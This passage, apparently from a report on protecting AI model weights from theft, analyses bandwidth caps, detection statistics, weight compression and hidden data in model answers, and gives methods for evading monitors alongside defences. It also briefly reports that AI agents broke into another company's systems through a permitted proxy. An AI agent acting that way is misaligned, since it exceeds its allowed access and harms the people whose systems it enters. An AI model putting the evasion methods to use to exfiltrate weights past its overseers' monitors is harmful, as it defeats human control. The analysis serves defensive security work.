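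Greenblatt also thought economics would keep outputs modest, because a developer who planned to generate vastly more text than the model saw in training would do better to spend the money on a stronger model. He therefore expected a model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training. By a common rule of thumb, efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens for the example model.

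This reasoning leaves a wide range for the total size of a model's output. If the example model generated 20 trillion tokens in its lifetime, they would take up 2.5 TB at 1 bit each, slightly more than the weights. A hundred times as many would take up 250 TB. The real total should be lower, since many of the tokens a model processes are questions and documents, which never have to be sent out. Greenblatt called the ratio of outputs to parameters the main uncertainty in the proposal.

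His most favourable estimate depended on models becoming much larger. He calculated that if a future 100 TB model wrote a short book for every person on Earth, the compressed books would be a tenth of the size of the weights. But the two large open-weight models of 2026 described earlier take up only about 1.5 TB each, and for a 2 TB model, the same compressed books would be five times the size of the weights. Closed models may be larger, but developers would be unwise to rely on models growing to make caps easier.

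The premise that a model's weights are much larger than its legitimate output is weakest for small models, which developers often train for cheap, heavy use. An attacker could send out a 50 GB model under a 10 Mb/s cap in 11 hours. RAND warns that output limits may become unworkable if small models become dangerous. Image outputs also weaken the premise, since two million 1 MB images total 2 TB.

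### Routes around the cap

If a cap misses an outbound path, a thief can send data as fast as that path allows. For example, if a developer limits its main gateway to 10 Mb/s but forgets a 1 Gb/s management port that also leads outside, the theft takes 4.4 hours instead of 18.5 days. RAND's limit at SL3 covers only one type of interface, so many such paths remain open. Closing them is the main improvement at SL4.

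Permitted connections deserve as much attention as forgotten ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, starting at a software proxy they had permission to use. A proxy passes requests on to other machines, so a bandwidth cap has to count all the traffic that goes through the proxy.

Exceptions and copies held by partners can also weaken a bandwidth limit. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still working to resolve and reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls in general. It requires partners who host its models to have equivalent controls, and its listed examples include audit logs and approval for access but not bandwidth limits. If a partner holds a complete copy behind a faster connection, the developer's own cap does not protect that copy.

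Outbound limits that are strict enough for each site can also be too loose in combination. If a developer with 20 facilities allowed each to send out 5% of the weights a year, an intruder who controlled all 20 could take a different part from each and have a complete copy after a year. The developer should therefore set one limit for the model and divide it among the sites.

Incoming data creates a small outgoing route, because a machine that downloads a file normally has to confirm the packets it receives. A data diode removes this route by making the link physically one-way. Greenblatt expected far more data to enter an inference data centre than to leave it, and suggested making some of the incoming cables one-way. RAND's inference design uses such links. But the data centre still has to send out answers, and a diode pointing outwards doesn't limit how much data leaves, so the outgoing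 path needs its own cap.

A thief could also encode data in the timing of permitted messages. Greenblatt expected that defenders could keep such leaks negligible, though perhaps only if the computers that operate the outgoing cable are free of intruders.

### Where the cap sits and who can raise it

The example cluster's back-end fabric needs hundreds of terabytes per second, so a useful bandwidth cap can't go between its accelerators and has to go around the whole cluster. A thief can still gather the weights onto one machine in under a minute, because the cap slows the theft only once the weights start to leave the cluster.

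RAND's "protected setup" can be anything from one server to an entire data centre. A boundary around a few inference servers contains little equipment to secure, but researchers and programs outside it will constantly need data from it. A wider boundary keeps more of that traffic inside but gives an intruder more machines on which to hide a copy.

A design can combine several boundaries. Greenblatt suggested an inner data centre for the weights, a neighbouring one for approved researchers, and an outer one to interact with users, with a limit on outbound data at each boundary. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the network outside each Weight Enclave also has no external connection, so weights that got past the cap would still be in a closed network.

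A software limit is a setting in a firewall, router or gateway. It can allow some users more bandwidth than others, or be raised for an approved delivery. But if an administrator can raise it with a command, so can an intruder with the administrator's access. An attack through the gateway's software could also remove the limit.

A hardware limit comes from the equipment itself. If the only link out can't run faster than 10 Mb/s, someone has to enter the building and replace it to raise the limit, because no command can. Many network ports can run at several speeds and let software choose, so a gigabit port set to 10 Mb/s still has only a software limit.

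No common Ethernet port is as slow as 25 kb/s, so a developer who wanted RAND's 5% would need a special device. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggests handling all outside contact through a very basic machine with no operating system and only a few functions, which would be much easier to check than a firewall with thousands of settings. Greenblatt also recommends optical taps on the outgoing fibre that feed several independent monitors, some built from unusual hardware and connected only to a display. An intruder would have to defeat all of them to hide an increase in traffic.

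### Limits on speed and limits on totals

A cap can limit the speed at which data leaves or the total amount that leaves in a given period. A speed limit is easy to build into hardware, but it is poorly suited to irregular work because researchers can't save unused capacity for later. A thief could also use the capacity that sits idle at night.

A total budget, such as 10 GB a day, lets legitimate users send their data whenever they need to. A thief can use the entire budget at once, but then other users' transfers fail and somebody will probably ask why. Enforcing the budget requires a counter that remembers past traffic, and anyone who can reset the counter can defeat the limit.

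Network engineers often combine the two in a "token bucket", where the tokens are permissions to send data. The bucket fills at a steady rate *r* and holds at most *b* bytes, so the most that can leave in time *t* is

$$B(t) = b + rt$$

Suppose the example developer sets *r* to 1 Mb/s and *b* to 40 GB. The developer can send one delta immediately, and the bucket then takes 3.7 days to refill. A thief who starts with a full bucket needs 181 days to extract the full weights instead of 185. Allowing the burst makes an occasional delivery possible and reduces security very little.

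The drawback is that the link has to be fast enough to carry the burst. If it runs at 1 Gb/s, an intruder who disables the counter needs only 4.4 hours to steal the weights. A 10 Mb/s link behind the same counter would be a sensible compromise. Sending the delta would take most of a working day, but an intruder who disabled the counter would still need 18.5 days.

### Whether the delay is long enough

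How long a bandwidth cap needs to delay a theft depends on whether anyone notices it. If a monitor at the boundary raises an alarm within minutes, even the 4.4 hours that the transfer takes at 1 Gb/s leaves time to check the approval and cut the connection. A thief who triggers no alarm can keep transferring data, so a cap can replace detection only if it delays the theft for as long as the model is worth stealing.

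If that period is two years, a cap of 254 kb/s would keep the full 2 TB from leaving before it ends. With RAND's tenfold margin, the cap would have to be 25 kb/s, which equals the 5% a year that RAND gives as its example for SL4. The two pieces of RAND's advice are therefore consistent for a developer who expects a model to be outdated after about two years, but they leave no slack if a thief finds a still smaller useful copy.

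A model can also stay dangerous after better ones have replaced it. Anthropic introduced its controls because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A terrorist group might still want a two-year-old model that no longer interests a commercial rival, unless equally capable models have become freely available in the meantime.

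An attacker may also not need to remove the weights. Greenblatt points out that someone who has taken over the data centre could run the model there without the developer's safeguards. The model's answers are small enough to pass through almost any bandwidth cap. He thinks this is probably much less bad than losing the weights, but could still do great harm.

### What a low cap would cost

Training across several sites is the hardest work to reconcile with a bandwidth cap. Each of the example model's sites would need an average of 16 Gb/s, as calculated earlier, to synchronise every 100 steps. That is far above any useful cap. At 10 Mb/s, the sites could exchange updates only once every 18.5 days.

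Physical media can carry more than a slow link. A courier who delivers 2 TB once a day provides the equivalent of 185 Mb/s. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges like this for reinforcement learning, but only as a speculative example. With 10-second steps, each site would train for 8,640 steps between exchanges instead of 100, and it isn't clear that training would still work well. In their draft, they ask for creative solutions and leave open whether anyone could secure a long-distance network link against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If such a link could be secured, the ban on direct links between enclaves might become unnecessary.

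Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when the rollout machines are outside the boundary. Sending them a 40 GB delta every ten minutes takes 533 Mb/s on average, and a thief could use the same capacity to copy out 2 TB in just over eight hours. Smaller deltas of 5 GB would allow a cap of 67 Mb/s, at which the theft would take 2.8 days. Neither limit would delay a thief for long, so a developer who wants a strict cap has to keep the rollout machines inside the boundary.

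Deliveries to partners are easier to move off the network because they are rare. A release that takes 18.5 days at 10 Mb/s could arrive the next day on an encrypted drive. Off-site backups can travel the same way. The developer then has to protect the drives and their keys, and staff have to handle each delivery by hand.

How much an outbound limit hinders researchers depends largely on whether they can work inside the boundary. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's internals, give users full access to the weights and would fail all three of its SL3 options. Studying a model's internals can also produce a lot of data. If one layer of a model produces 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each per token, a monthly quota of 1 GB covers only about 30,000 tokens. A commenter on Greenblatt's post described a more ordinary case, in which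 an employee runs thousands of test questions and wants to analyse the answers on an office computer.

In both cases the practical answer is to move the analysis to the data and send out only the results. Greenblatt would give researchers machines next to the inference data centre and also limit what leaves those machines. Thiergart and colleagues would put data-heavy systems inside the Weight Enclave.

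Security monitoring has to follow the same rule. The port readings described earlier come to about 5 GB a day for the example cluster, which would use almost half of a 1 Mb/s cap and is 18 times the daily allowance under RAND's 5%. The collector therefore has to be inside the boundary and send out only alerts and summaries.

The system does not need to send out everything a model writes. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the system can remove these before sending the answer out. If it generates several answers and selects the best, it can keep the others inside as well. Greenblatt would keep the discarded text for later inspection and have another AI system monitor it. For automated research, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the protected model send out only a general plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside the enclave would carry out.

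These measures suit the network described in the draft better than they suit a public service. That network has no publicly accessible systems, and it is intended mainly for a developer whose models work mostly on the developer's own research. RAND's inference data centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

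A cluster that only trains models at a single site is probably the best place to start capping outbound bandwidth. It serves no customers and needs to send out very little data, so a strict cap would disrupt it least. Greenblatt suggested training models in a separate data centre, with tighter limits than the one for inference, and carrying the finished weights to the inference site by hand.

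## Slow, split and compressed transfers: what they gain and what bounds them

A bandwidth cap sets the minimum time needed to move the weights out. A thief can still take longer, split the transfer across several paths or compress the weights first. A slower transfer completely defeats some monitors but gives others more chances to detect it, while compression helps the thief against almost all of them.

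### Pacing against three kinds of detector

A rate alarm goes off when outbound traffic exceeds a set speed or daily amount. A transfer paced to stay below that limit never triggers it, however much data leaves in total. An alarm set at 100 GB a day would miss 2 TB sent evenly over 185 days, which is about 10.8 GB a day.

Sending the weights slowly doesn't help a thief evade a volume detector, because every byte has the same chance of exposing the theft. Packet sampling works roughly this way, since the expected number of samples depends on how many bytes are sent, not how fast. Suppose each gigabyte has a 0.1% chance of drawing an analyst's attention. The chance that 2,000 GB leave unnoticed is then 0.999^2000, or 13.5%, whether the transfer takes a day or a year.

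An intruder also runs a risk just by staying in the network. Administrators change passwords and patch software, colleagues notice odd logins, and security teams search old records. If this presence risk is a fixed *p* per day, the chance of remaining unnoticed for *T* days is

$$(1-p)^T$$

If the chance of detection is 1% a day, slowing the transfer makes the thief more likely to be caught. 83% of thefts lasting 18.5 days would go unnoticed, but only 16% of those lasting 185 days.

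| Time taken to send 2 TB | Data per day | Unnoticed by a rate alarm at 100 GB a day | Unnoticed by a volume detector at 0.1% per GB | Unnoticed at a presence risk of 1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,000 GB | Never | 13.5% | 99% |
| 18.5 days | 108 GB | Never | 13.5% | 83% |
| 185 days | 10.8 GB | Always | 13.5% | 16% |
| 2 years | 2.7 GB | Always | 13.5% | 0.07% |

A rate alarm is still useful because it forces the thief to take longer, which increases the presence risk. If all three detectors work independently, the defender's worst case is a theft that stays just under the alarm threshold and takes 20 days, which would succeed 11% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 10 GB a day extends the theft to 200 days and cuts its chance of success to 1.8%.

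The presence figures depend on every intruder facing the same risk of detection, which is unlikely. Suppose half of them face a risk of 2% a day and the other half face none, perhaps because they are employees whose accounts belong there. The average is still 1% at the start, but 51% of thefts lasting 185 days would go unnoticed instead of 16%. A developer worried about insiders therefore shouldn't assume that a long theft will eventually be noticed.

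### How evidence accumulates over months

A defender can also monitor the running total. Suppose a gateway's legitimate traffic varies from day to day with a standard deviation of *s*, and each day's variation is independent of the next. Variances of independent quantities add up, so after *T* days the legitimate total has a variance of *Ts*² and a standard deviation of *s*√*T*. A theft of size *S* adds *S* to that total, however the thief spreads it out. The theft therefore stands out by

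$$z=\frac{S}{s\sqrt{T}}$$

standard deviations. Spreading a theft over four times as many days only halves *z*.

A theft of 2 TB over 185 days gives a *z* of about 15 at a gateway with 10 GB of daily noise, which is unmistakable, but only about 0.15 at a gateway with 1 TB of daily noise, which is too small to notice. If the alarm goes off at three standard deviations and the noise is normally distributed, the defender catches a theft 98% of the time when *z* is about 5. The last column of the table shows how long the thief could take before *z* fell below 5.

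| Daily noise at the gateway | *z* for 2 TB over 18.5 days | *z* for 2 TB over 185 days | Longest theft with a *z* of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 47 | 15 | 4.4 years |
| 100 GB | 4.7 | 1.5 | 16 days |
| 1 TB | 0.47 | 0.15 | Less than a day |

Under the same formula, the amount a thief can take at a fixed *z* grows only with the square root of time. With 10 GB of daily noise, a thief staying below a *z* of 3 could take about 570 GB in a year and would need 12 years to take 2 TB.

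Communication theorists have proved a similar result, the square-root law, for a sender who hides a message in a noisy channel while a "warden" listens. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) explains that the sender can reliably convey at most on the order of √*n* bits in *n* uses of the channel at a fixed risk of detection. The law also appears in steganography (hiding data inside innocent-looking data), according to *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024). These theorems are about signals, not daily byte totals, so they are only an analogy for a gateway.

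The law has exceptions. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) cites work in which artificial noise or uncertainty about the channel lets the hidden message grow in proportion to time. A gateway has the same weakness if the defender is unsure what normal traffic is. If the estimate of average daily traffic is off by 10 GB, the error adds up to 1.85 TB after 185 days, almost as large as the theft.

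Even a careful estimate adds some error. A defender who learns the average from 30 clean days carries the error in that average into every later day, and the standard deviation of the total becomes

$$s\sqrt{T+\frac{T^2}{30}}$$

With 10 GB of daily noise, *z* for the 185-day theft falls from 15 to 5.5. If the theft was already under way during the 30 days used to calculate the normal average, that average would include the stolen traffic, and the defender might never notice the theft.

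Reconciliation avoids much of this problem because it subtracts the traffic explained by approved deliveries instead of comparing the total with a learned average. Only the unexplained remainder then counts as noise. The 2026 paper on side information has a parallel result, in which the residual noise determines how much a sender can hide. A gateway that sends several terabytes a day can therefore have little noise in which to hide a transfer, if records account for nearly all of its traffic.

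A bandwidth cap slows the theft and also limits how much the gateway's daily traffic can vary. A quantity that always lies between zero and *C* can't have a standard deviation above *C*/2. Under a cap of 1 Mb/s, at most 10.8 GB can leave in a day, so the standard deviation of daily traffic is at most 5.4 GB. A thief who used half of that capacity would need 370 days to send 2 TB, and if the daily variations were independent, the theft would stand out by at least 19 standard deviations of the 370-day total. Under a cap of 1 Gb/s, the daily standard deviation could be as high as 5.4 TB, so the cap wouldn't guarantee that a 2 TB theft stood out.

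Services that send a lot of text can reduce both the cap and the noise by compressing their answers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, reports that a general-purpose language model compressed chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size, and that versions of the model adapted to particular topics reached 9%. By the post's estimate, compression could increase the minimum time needed to steal a 1 TB model from one day to about ten for a company that sends out 1 TB of text a day.

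Compression could improve detection just as much. If a service's daily output varies by 100 GB and compression cuts that variation to 9 GB, *z* for the 185-day theft rises from 1.5 to 16, assuming the text compresses about equally well every day.

### Totals across ports, machines and destinations

Splitting a theft works against a monitor that checks each path separately. Suppose a developer has 20 gateways, each with 10 GB of daily noise, and a thief sends 2 TB out in equal parts through all of them over 185 days. At each gateway, *z* is only 0.74. If the defender adds the 20 totals, the noise grows by a factor of the square root of 20 while the stolen volume grows by a factor of 20, so *z* rises to 3.3.

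The defender needs to test each gateway separately as well as the combined total. If the same theft used only one of the 20 gateways, *z* would be 15 at that gateway but 3.3 in the combined total, because the other 19 would add only noise.

The same reasoning applies to splitting a transfer across machines or destinations. A rule that ignored anything under 10 GB per destination would miss 2 GB sent to each of 1,000 addresses, but the sender's total would still be 2 TB. If many machines sent small parts to one account, the total for that account would reveal the transfer. A thief could split the transfer across both senders and destinations, so defenders also need to track the total crossing the whole weight boundary, which doesn't depend on identifying either end.

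Rinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, or 200 MB per server for the example model. They conclude that no single way of pooling evidence is right for every attack, because the defender doesn't know in advance whether a thief will concentrate on one user, one machine or a small part of everyone's traffic.

Testing more totals creates more chances of a false alarm. If the noise is normally distributed, testing 1,000 totals a day with a threshold of three standard deviations would produce more than one false alarm a day, while a threshold of five would produce one in almost ten years. Real traffic has more extreme days than a normal distribution, so the developer should set the threshold from its own traffic history.

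The defender also has to keep the daily totals for long enough. With 10 GB of daily noise, keeping only 30 days of history lowers *z* for the 185-day theft from 15 to 5.9. The totals take little storage, since two years of them for 20 gateways is 14,600 numbers.

### How far the weights can shrink

Compression reduces the amount of data a thief has to transfer, which both a cap and a volume detector depend on. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could compress the weights. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, and they need the compressed version to work straight away. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

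The method clusters similar small groups of weights and replaces each group with a short code for its cluster. Decoding gives only approximate weights, and further training restores some of the lost accuracy. The researchers measured the result with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score | Uncompressed score |
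|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 70.5 |

Compressing the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter shrank it about 14-fold and lowered its exam score by 1.6 percentage points. The paper's main claim gives these figures as 16-fold and 1.6%. The exam may also understate the damage. On ordinary web text, the model's average log loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

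The larger model did much worse. At 1.52 bits per parameter, it lost 22 points, almost half of its advantage over guessing. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model, so more training might have recovered more. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a bigger model can shrink 16-fold with almost no loss.

The claim of up to 100-fold compression has the least support. Brown and colleagues found that the weights of Llama-3-70B changed very little on average even when compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter. But a small average change doesn't guarantee a working model, and they didn't have the resources to test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

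A defender should probably plan for 16-fold compression anyway, because an attacker who steals a frontier model may be able to do far more repair work than these researchers. The example model would then fit into 125 GB. The table also shows the untested 160-fold case, at 12.5 GB.

| Cap | Time for 125 GB (16-fold) | Time for 12.5 GB (160-fold, untested) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 17 minutes | 100 seconds |
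| 100 Mb/s | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 Mb/s | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 Mb/s | 11.6 days | 28 hours |
| 25 kb/s | 15 months | 46 days |
| 5 kb/s | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |

At 1 Mb/s, stealing the 125 GB copy takes 11.6 days, compared with 185 for the full weights. To make the theft of that copy take two years, the developer would have to cap transfers at 16 kb/s, or 171 MB a day. That cap allows about 3% of the full weights out per year, which is stricter than the 5% RAND gives as its example for SL4.

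Detection also becomes harder. The volume detector described earlier would miss 88% of thefts instead of 13.5%. At a presence risk of 1% a day, 89% of thefts lasting 11.6 days would go unnoticed. If the thief sent the same amount per day as before, *z* at a gateway with 10 GB of daily noise would fall from 15 to 3.7.

These ratios are relative to 16-bit weights. A model that already uses 4-bit weights would shrink only fourfold to reach 1 bit per parameter, so parameter count is a safer basis for planning than file size.

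Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft through a public service would take:

$$T=\frac{M\times c}{E\times N\times h}$$

*M* is the model's size in bits, *E* is the output per user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and *h* (*s* in the paper) is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. *c* has to be the fraction of the size that remains after compression, although the paper describes it as the reduction in size. The researchers use 1/32 in their estimate, and entering 32 instead would make the calculated time 1,024 times too long.

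They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion 16-bit parameters, 200,000 compromised accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. For text alone, the formula gives 188 days with compression and more than 16 years without it. At their assumed detection risk of 0.1% a day, compression raises the chance of success from 0.25% to 83%. But this requires 32-fold compression, and their small model lost eight points on the exam at 28-fold.

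The formula is less convincing for services that send more data. With real-time video, the compressed theft would take seven minutes by this formula, and the chance of detection would be almost zero because it depends only on how long the theft lasts. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for a busier attacker being easier to detect. A detector that measures traffic volume would address this.

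Each term in the formula also suggests a defence. If identity checks cut the attacker's accounts from 200,000 to 2,000, the text-only theft would take 51 years. A thief could not use the much larger image, sound and video outputs if the machines that produce them were kept separate from those that hold the language model's weights.

Making the weights harder to compress has helped little so far. Brown and colleagues trained a small model to have less regular weights, but this made compression only 3–10% harder. They had more success with a forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit label in the weights that can't stop a theft but can record when and where a copy originated. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test it against deliberate removal or against the amount of training needed to repair the small compressed model, which was about 800 times as much.

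### Checking the answers a model sends out

Byte totals are a poor defence against an intruder who hides pieces of the weights in a model's ordinary answers, because an answer with hidden data can be the same size as one without it. Replaying answers on a trusted server, as described earlier, works better.

Language models choose each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed, so replaying a question with the same model and seed should give the same answer. In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, a secure log records every question, answer and seed, and an isolated server replays a random selection of them. Replaying takes less computing time than generating because the server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of token by token.

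Rounding makes some honest replays differ, so the verifier has to accept any token that rounding could plausibly have produced. This tolerance determines how much data a thief can hide. If the verifier would accept *A* tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ *A* bits of hidden data, which is zero when it would accept only one token.

Rinberg and colleagues prove three limits, which differ in what the attacker knows. The most general one applies even if the compromised server and the person collecting the answers both know the seed, and it depends on how many answers the verifier would accept. They think a skilled attacker could get close to this limit.

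The other two limits apply only if the collector doesn't know the seed. The first also requires a cap on how many alternative answers the server can try. About 2% of positions in the experiments had two plausible tokens, which puts this limit at roughly 0.02 bits per token. The second requires the server to commit to each token before it receives the random number for the next. This limit is supposed to be even stricter, but the printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same 2%, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

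In tests on the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the verifier cut the capacity for hidden data to less than 0.5% of its original level. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a 1 TB model through a service with about 1 TB of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. They give the false-alarm rate as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction. Over a billion tokens, the first rate would produce fewer than 10 million false flags and the second 100,000.

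The 200-day estimate also holds only if the weights can't be compressed. With 16-fold compression, the theft would take 12.5 days. Suppose the example model writes 20 trillion tokens in its lifetime. At 0.02 bits per token, all of its answers could carry 50 GB, less than half of a compressed copy. At about 0.08 bits per token, which is 0.5% of the roughly 16 bits a token can represent, they could carry 200 GB, more than a full compressed copy.

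All these limits depend on several conditions:

- The log is complete and nobody can alter it.
- The verifier runs honestly.
- The attacker can't predict which answers it will replay.
- Every outgoing answer belongs to a real question.
- The attacker can't choose the random numbers or send data by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

The verifier can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has about the same chance of including at least 100. The verifier may still fail to recognise them, because a careful attacker would make each one look like an honest answer with a few rounding errors.

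Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this with the sequential test described earlier, which combines weak evidence from many answers. Honest mismatches occur mostly where two tokens have nearly equal scores, so the test records how wide the gap was as well as whether a mismatch occurred. It tracks seven events, each of which requires a mismatch with a wider gap than the one before. After each answer, the score for an event is multiplied by

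$$1+\lambda(A-q)$$

where *A* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, *q* is an upper estimate of how often it occurs in honest answers, and *λ* depends only on earlier answers. If the server is honest, the expected value of this factor is at most 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then limits the chance that the average of the seven scores ever reaches 200 to 1 in 200. Adding another 0.5% for the chance that *q* is too low gives the overall false-alarm limit of 1%.

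Attackers who knew the seed could restrict themselves to near-ties, and detection then depended on how noisy the model's honest answers were. The test caught every simulated leak on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers, but caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. About three times as many of Qwen3-30B-A3B's honest tokens disagreed with the replay, including more with wide gaps.

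Those 250 answers could have carried less than 300 bytes of hidden data, so the experiment covered only a tiny part of a real theft. A longer test would help only if the attack made an event more frequent than *q*. When *q* is estimated from 125 answers, an event that never occurred in them still gets a *q* of 5.6%, so an attack could cause that event in up to 5.6% of answers and a longer test wouldn't help. With 125,000 answers, *q* for such an event would be about 0.006%. A large service could easily collect that many, but it would need to know that the server was honest at the time and that the questions, model, hardware and software stayed the same afterwards.

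Reducing the rounding differences would leave less room for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues found that 99.8% of positions had only one continuation when they ran a model repeatedly on their own machine, compared with about 95% for a model on OpenAI's service. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that makes answers repeatable by checking tokens in a fixed order of calculation before releasing them. If such a system made plausible alternatives ten times rarer, the limit would fall from 0.02 bits per token to 0.002, though LLM-42 wasn't designed to prevent theft. Replays can also help find faults. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a similar check could reliably detect within 300 tokens whether a provider had secretly switched to a 4-bit version of a model.

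None of this protects small secrets well. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key at 0.030 bits per token would take about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length in the experiment. A thief who already had an encrypted backup of the weights could then read it. Backups therefore belong inside the weight boundary, and their keys should never be on a server that answers public queries.

### When a slow theft is no longer worthwhile

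A theft that takes years may deliver an obsolete model. Rinberg and colleagues aim to make undetected theft this slow, so that an attacker who wants the model sooner has to risk detection.

How long a theft can take and still be worthwhile depends on how quickly better models appear. If a model's commercial value halves every six months, a theft that takes 185 days yields a model worth about half its initial value, and one that takes two years yields a model worth a sixteenth. At a presence risk of 1% a day, the expected value of the 185-day theft is about 8% of the model's initial value. This loss of value would deter a commercial rival more than a terrorist group.

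Replacing a model doesn't necessarily interrupt a theft in progress. A slow thief can keep reading the old checkpoint until the developer deletes it, or store a hidden copy inside the boundary. Deleting unneeded old checkpoints removes the first option. Further training may not disrupt the theft much either, because it can leave most stored values unchanged, as the measurements of reinforcement learning showed.

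Brown and colleagues tested a defense in which the server regularly rewrites some of its weights in a different but mathematically equivalent form. The model's answers stay the same, but pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could convert such pieces back into a common form, and they recovered useful weights from one layer of a small model with little effort. Recovering the whole model was much harder, so the method might still delay a patient thief, but they didn't measure the delay. It also doesn't protect against a thief who copies all the weights at once to a hidden place inside the boundary and then sends that copy out slowly.
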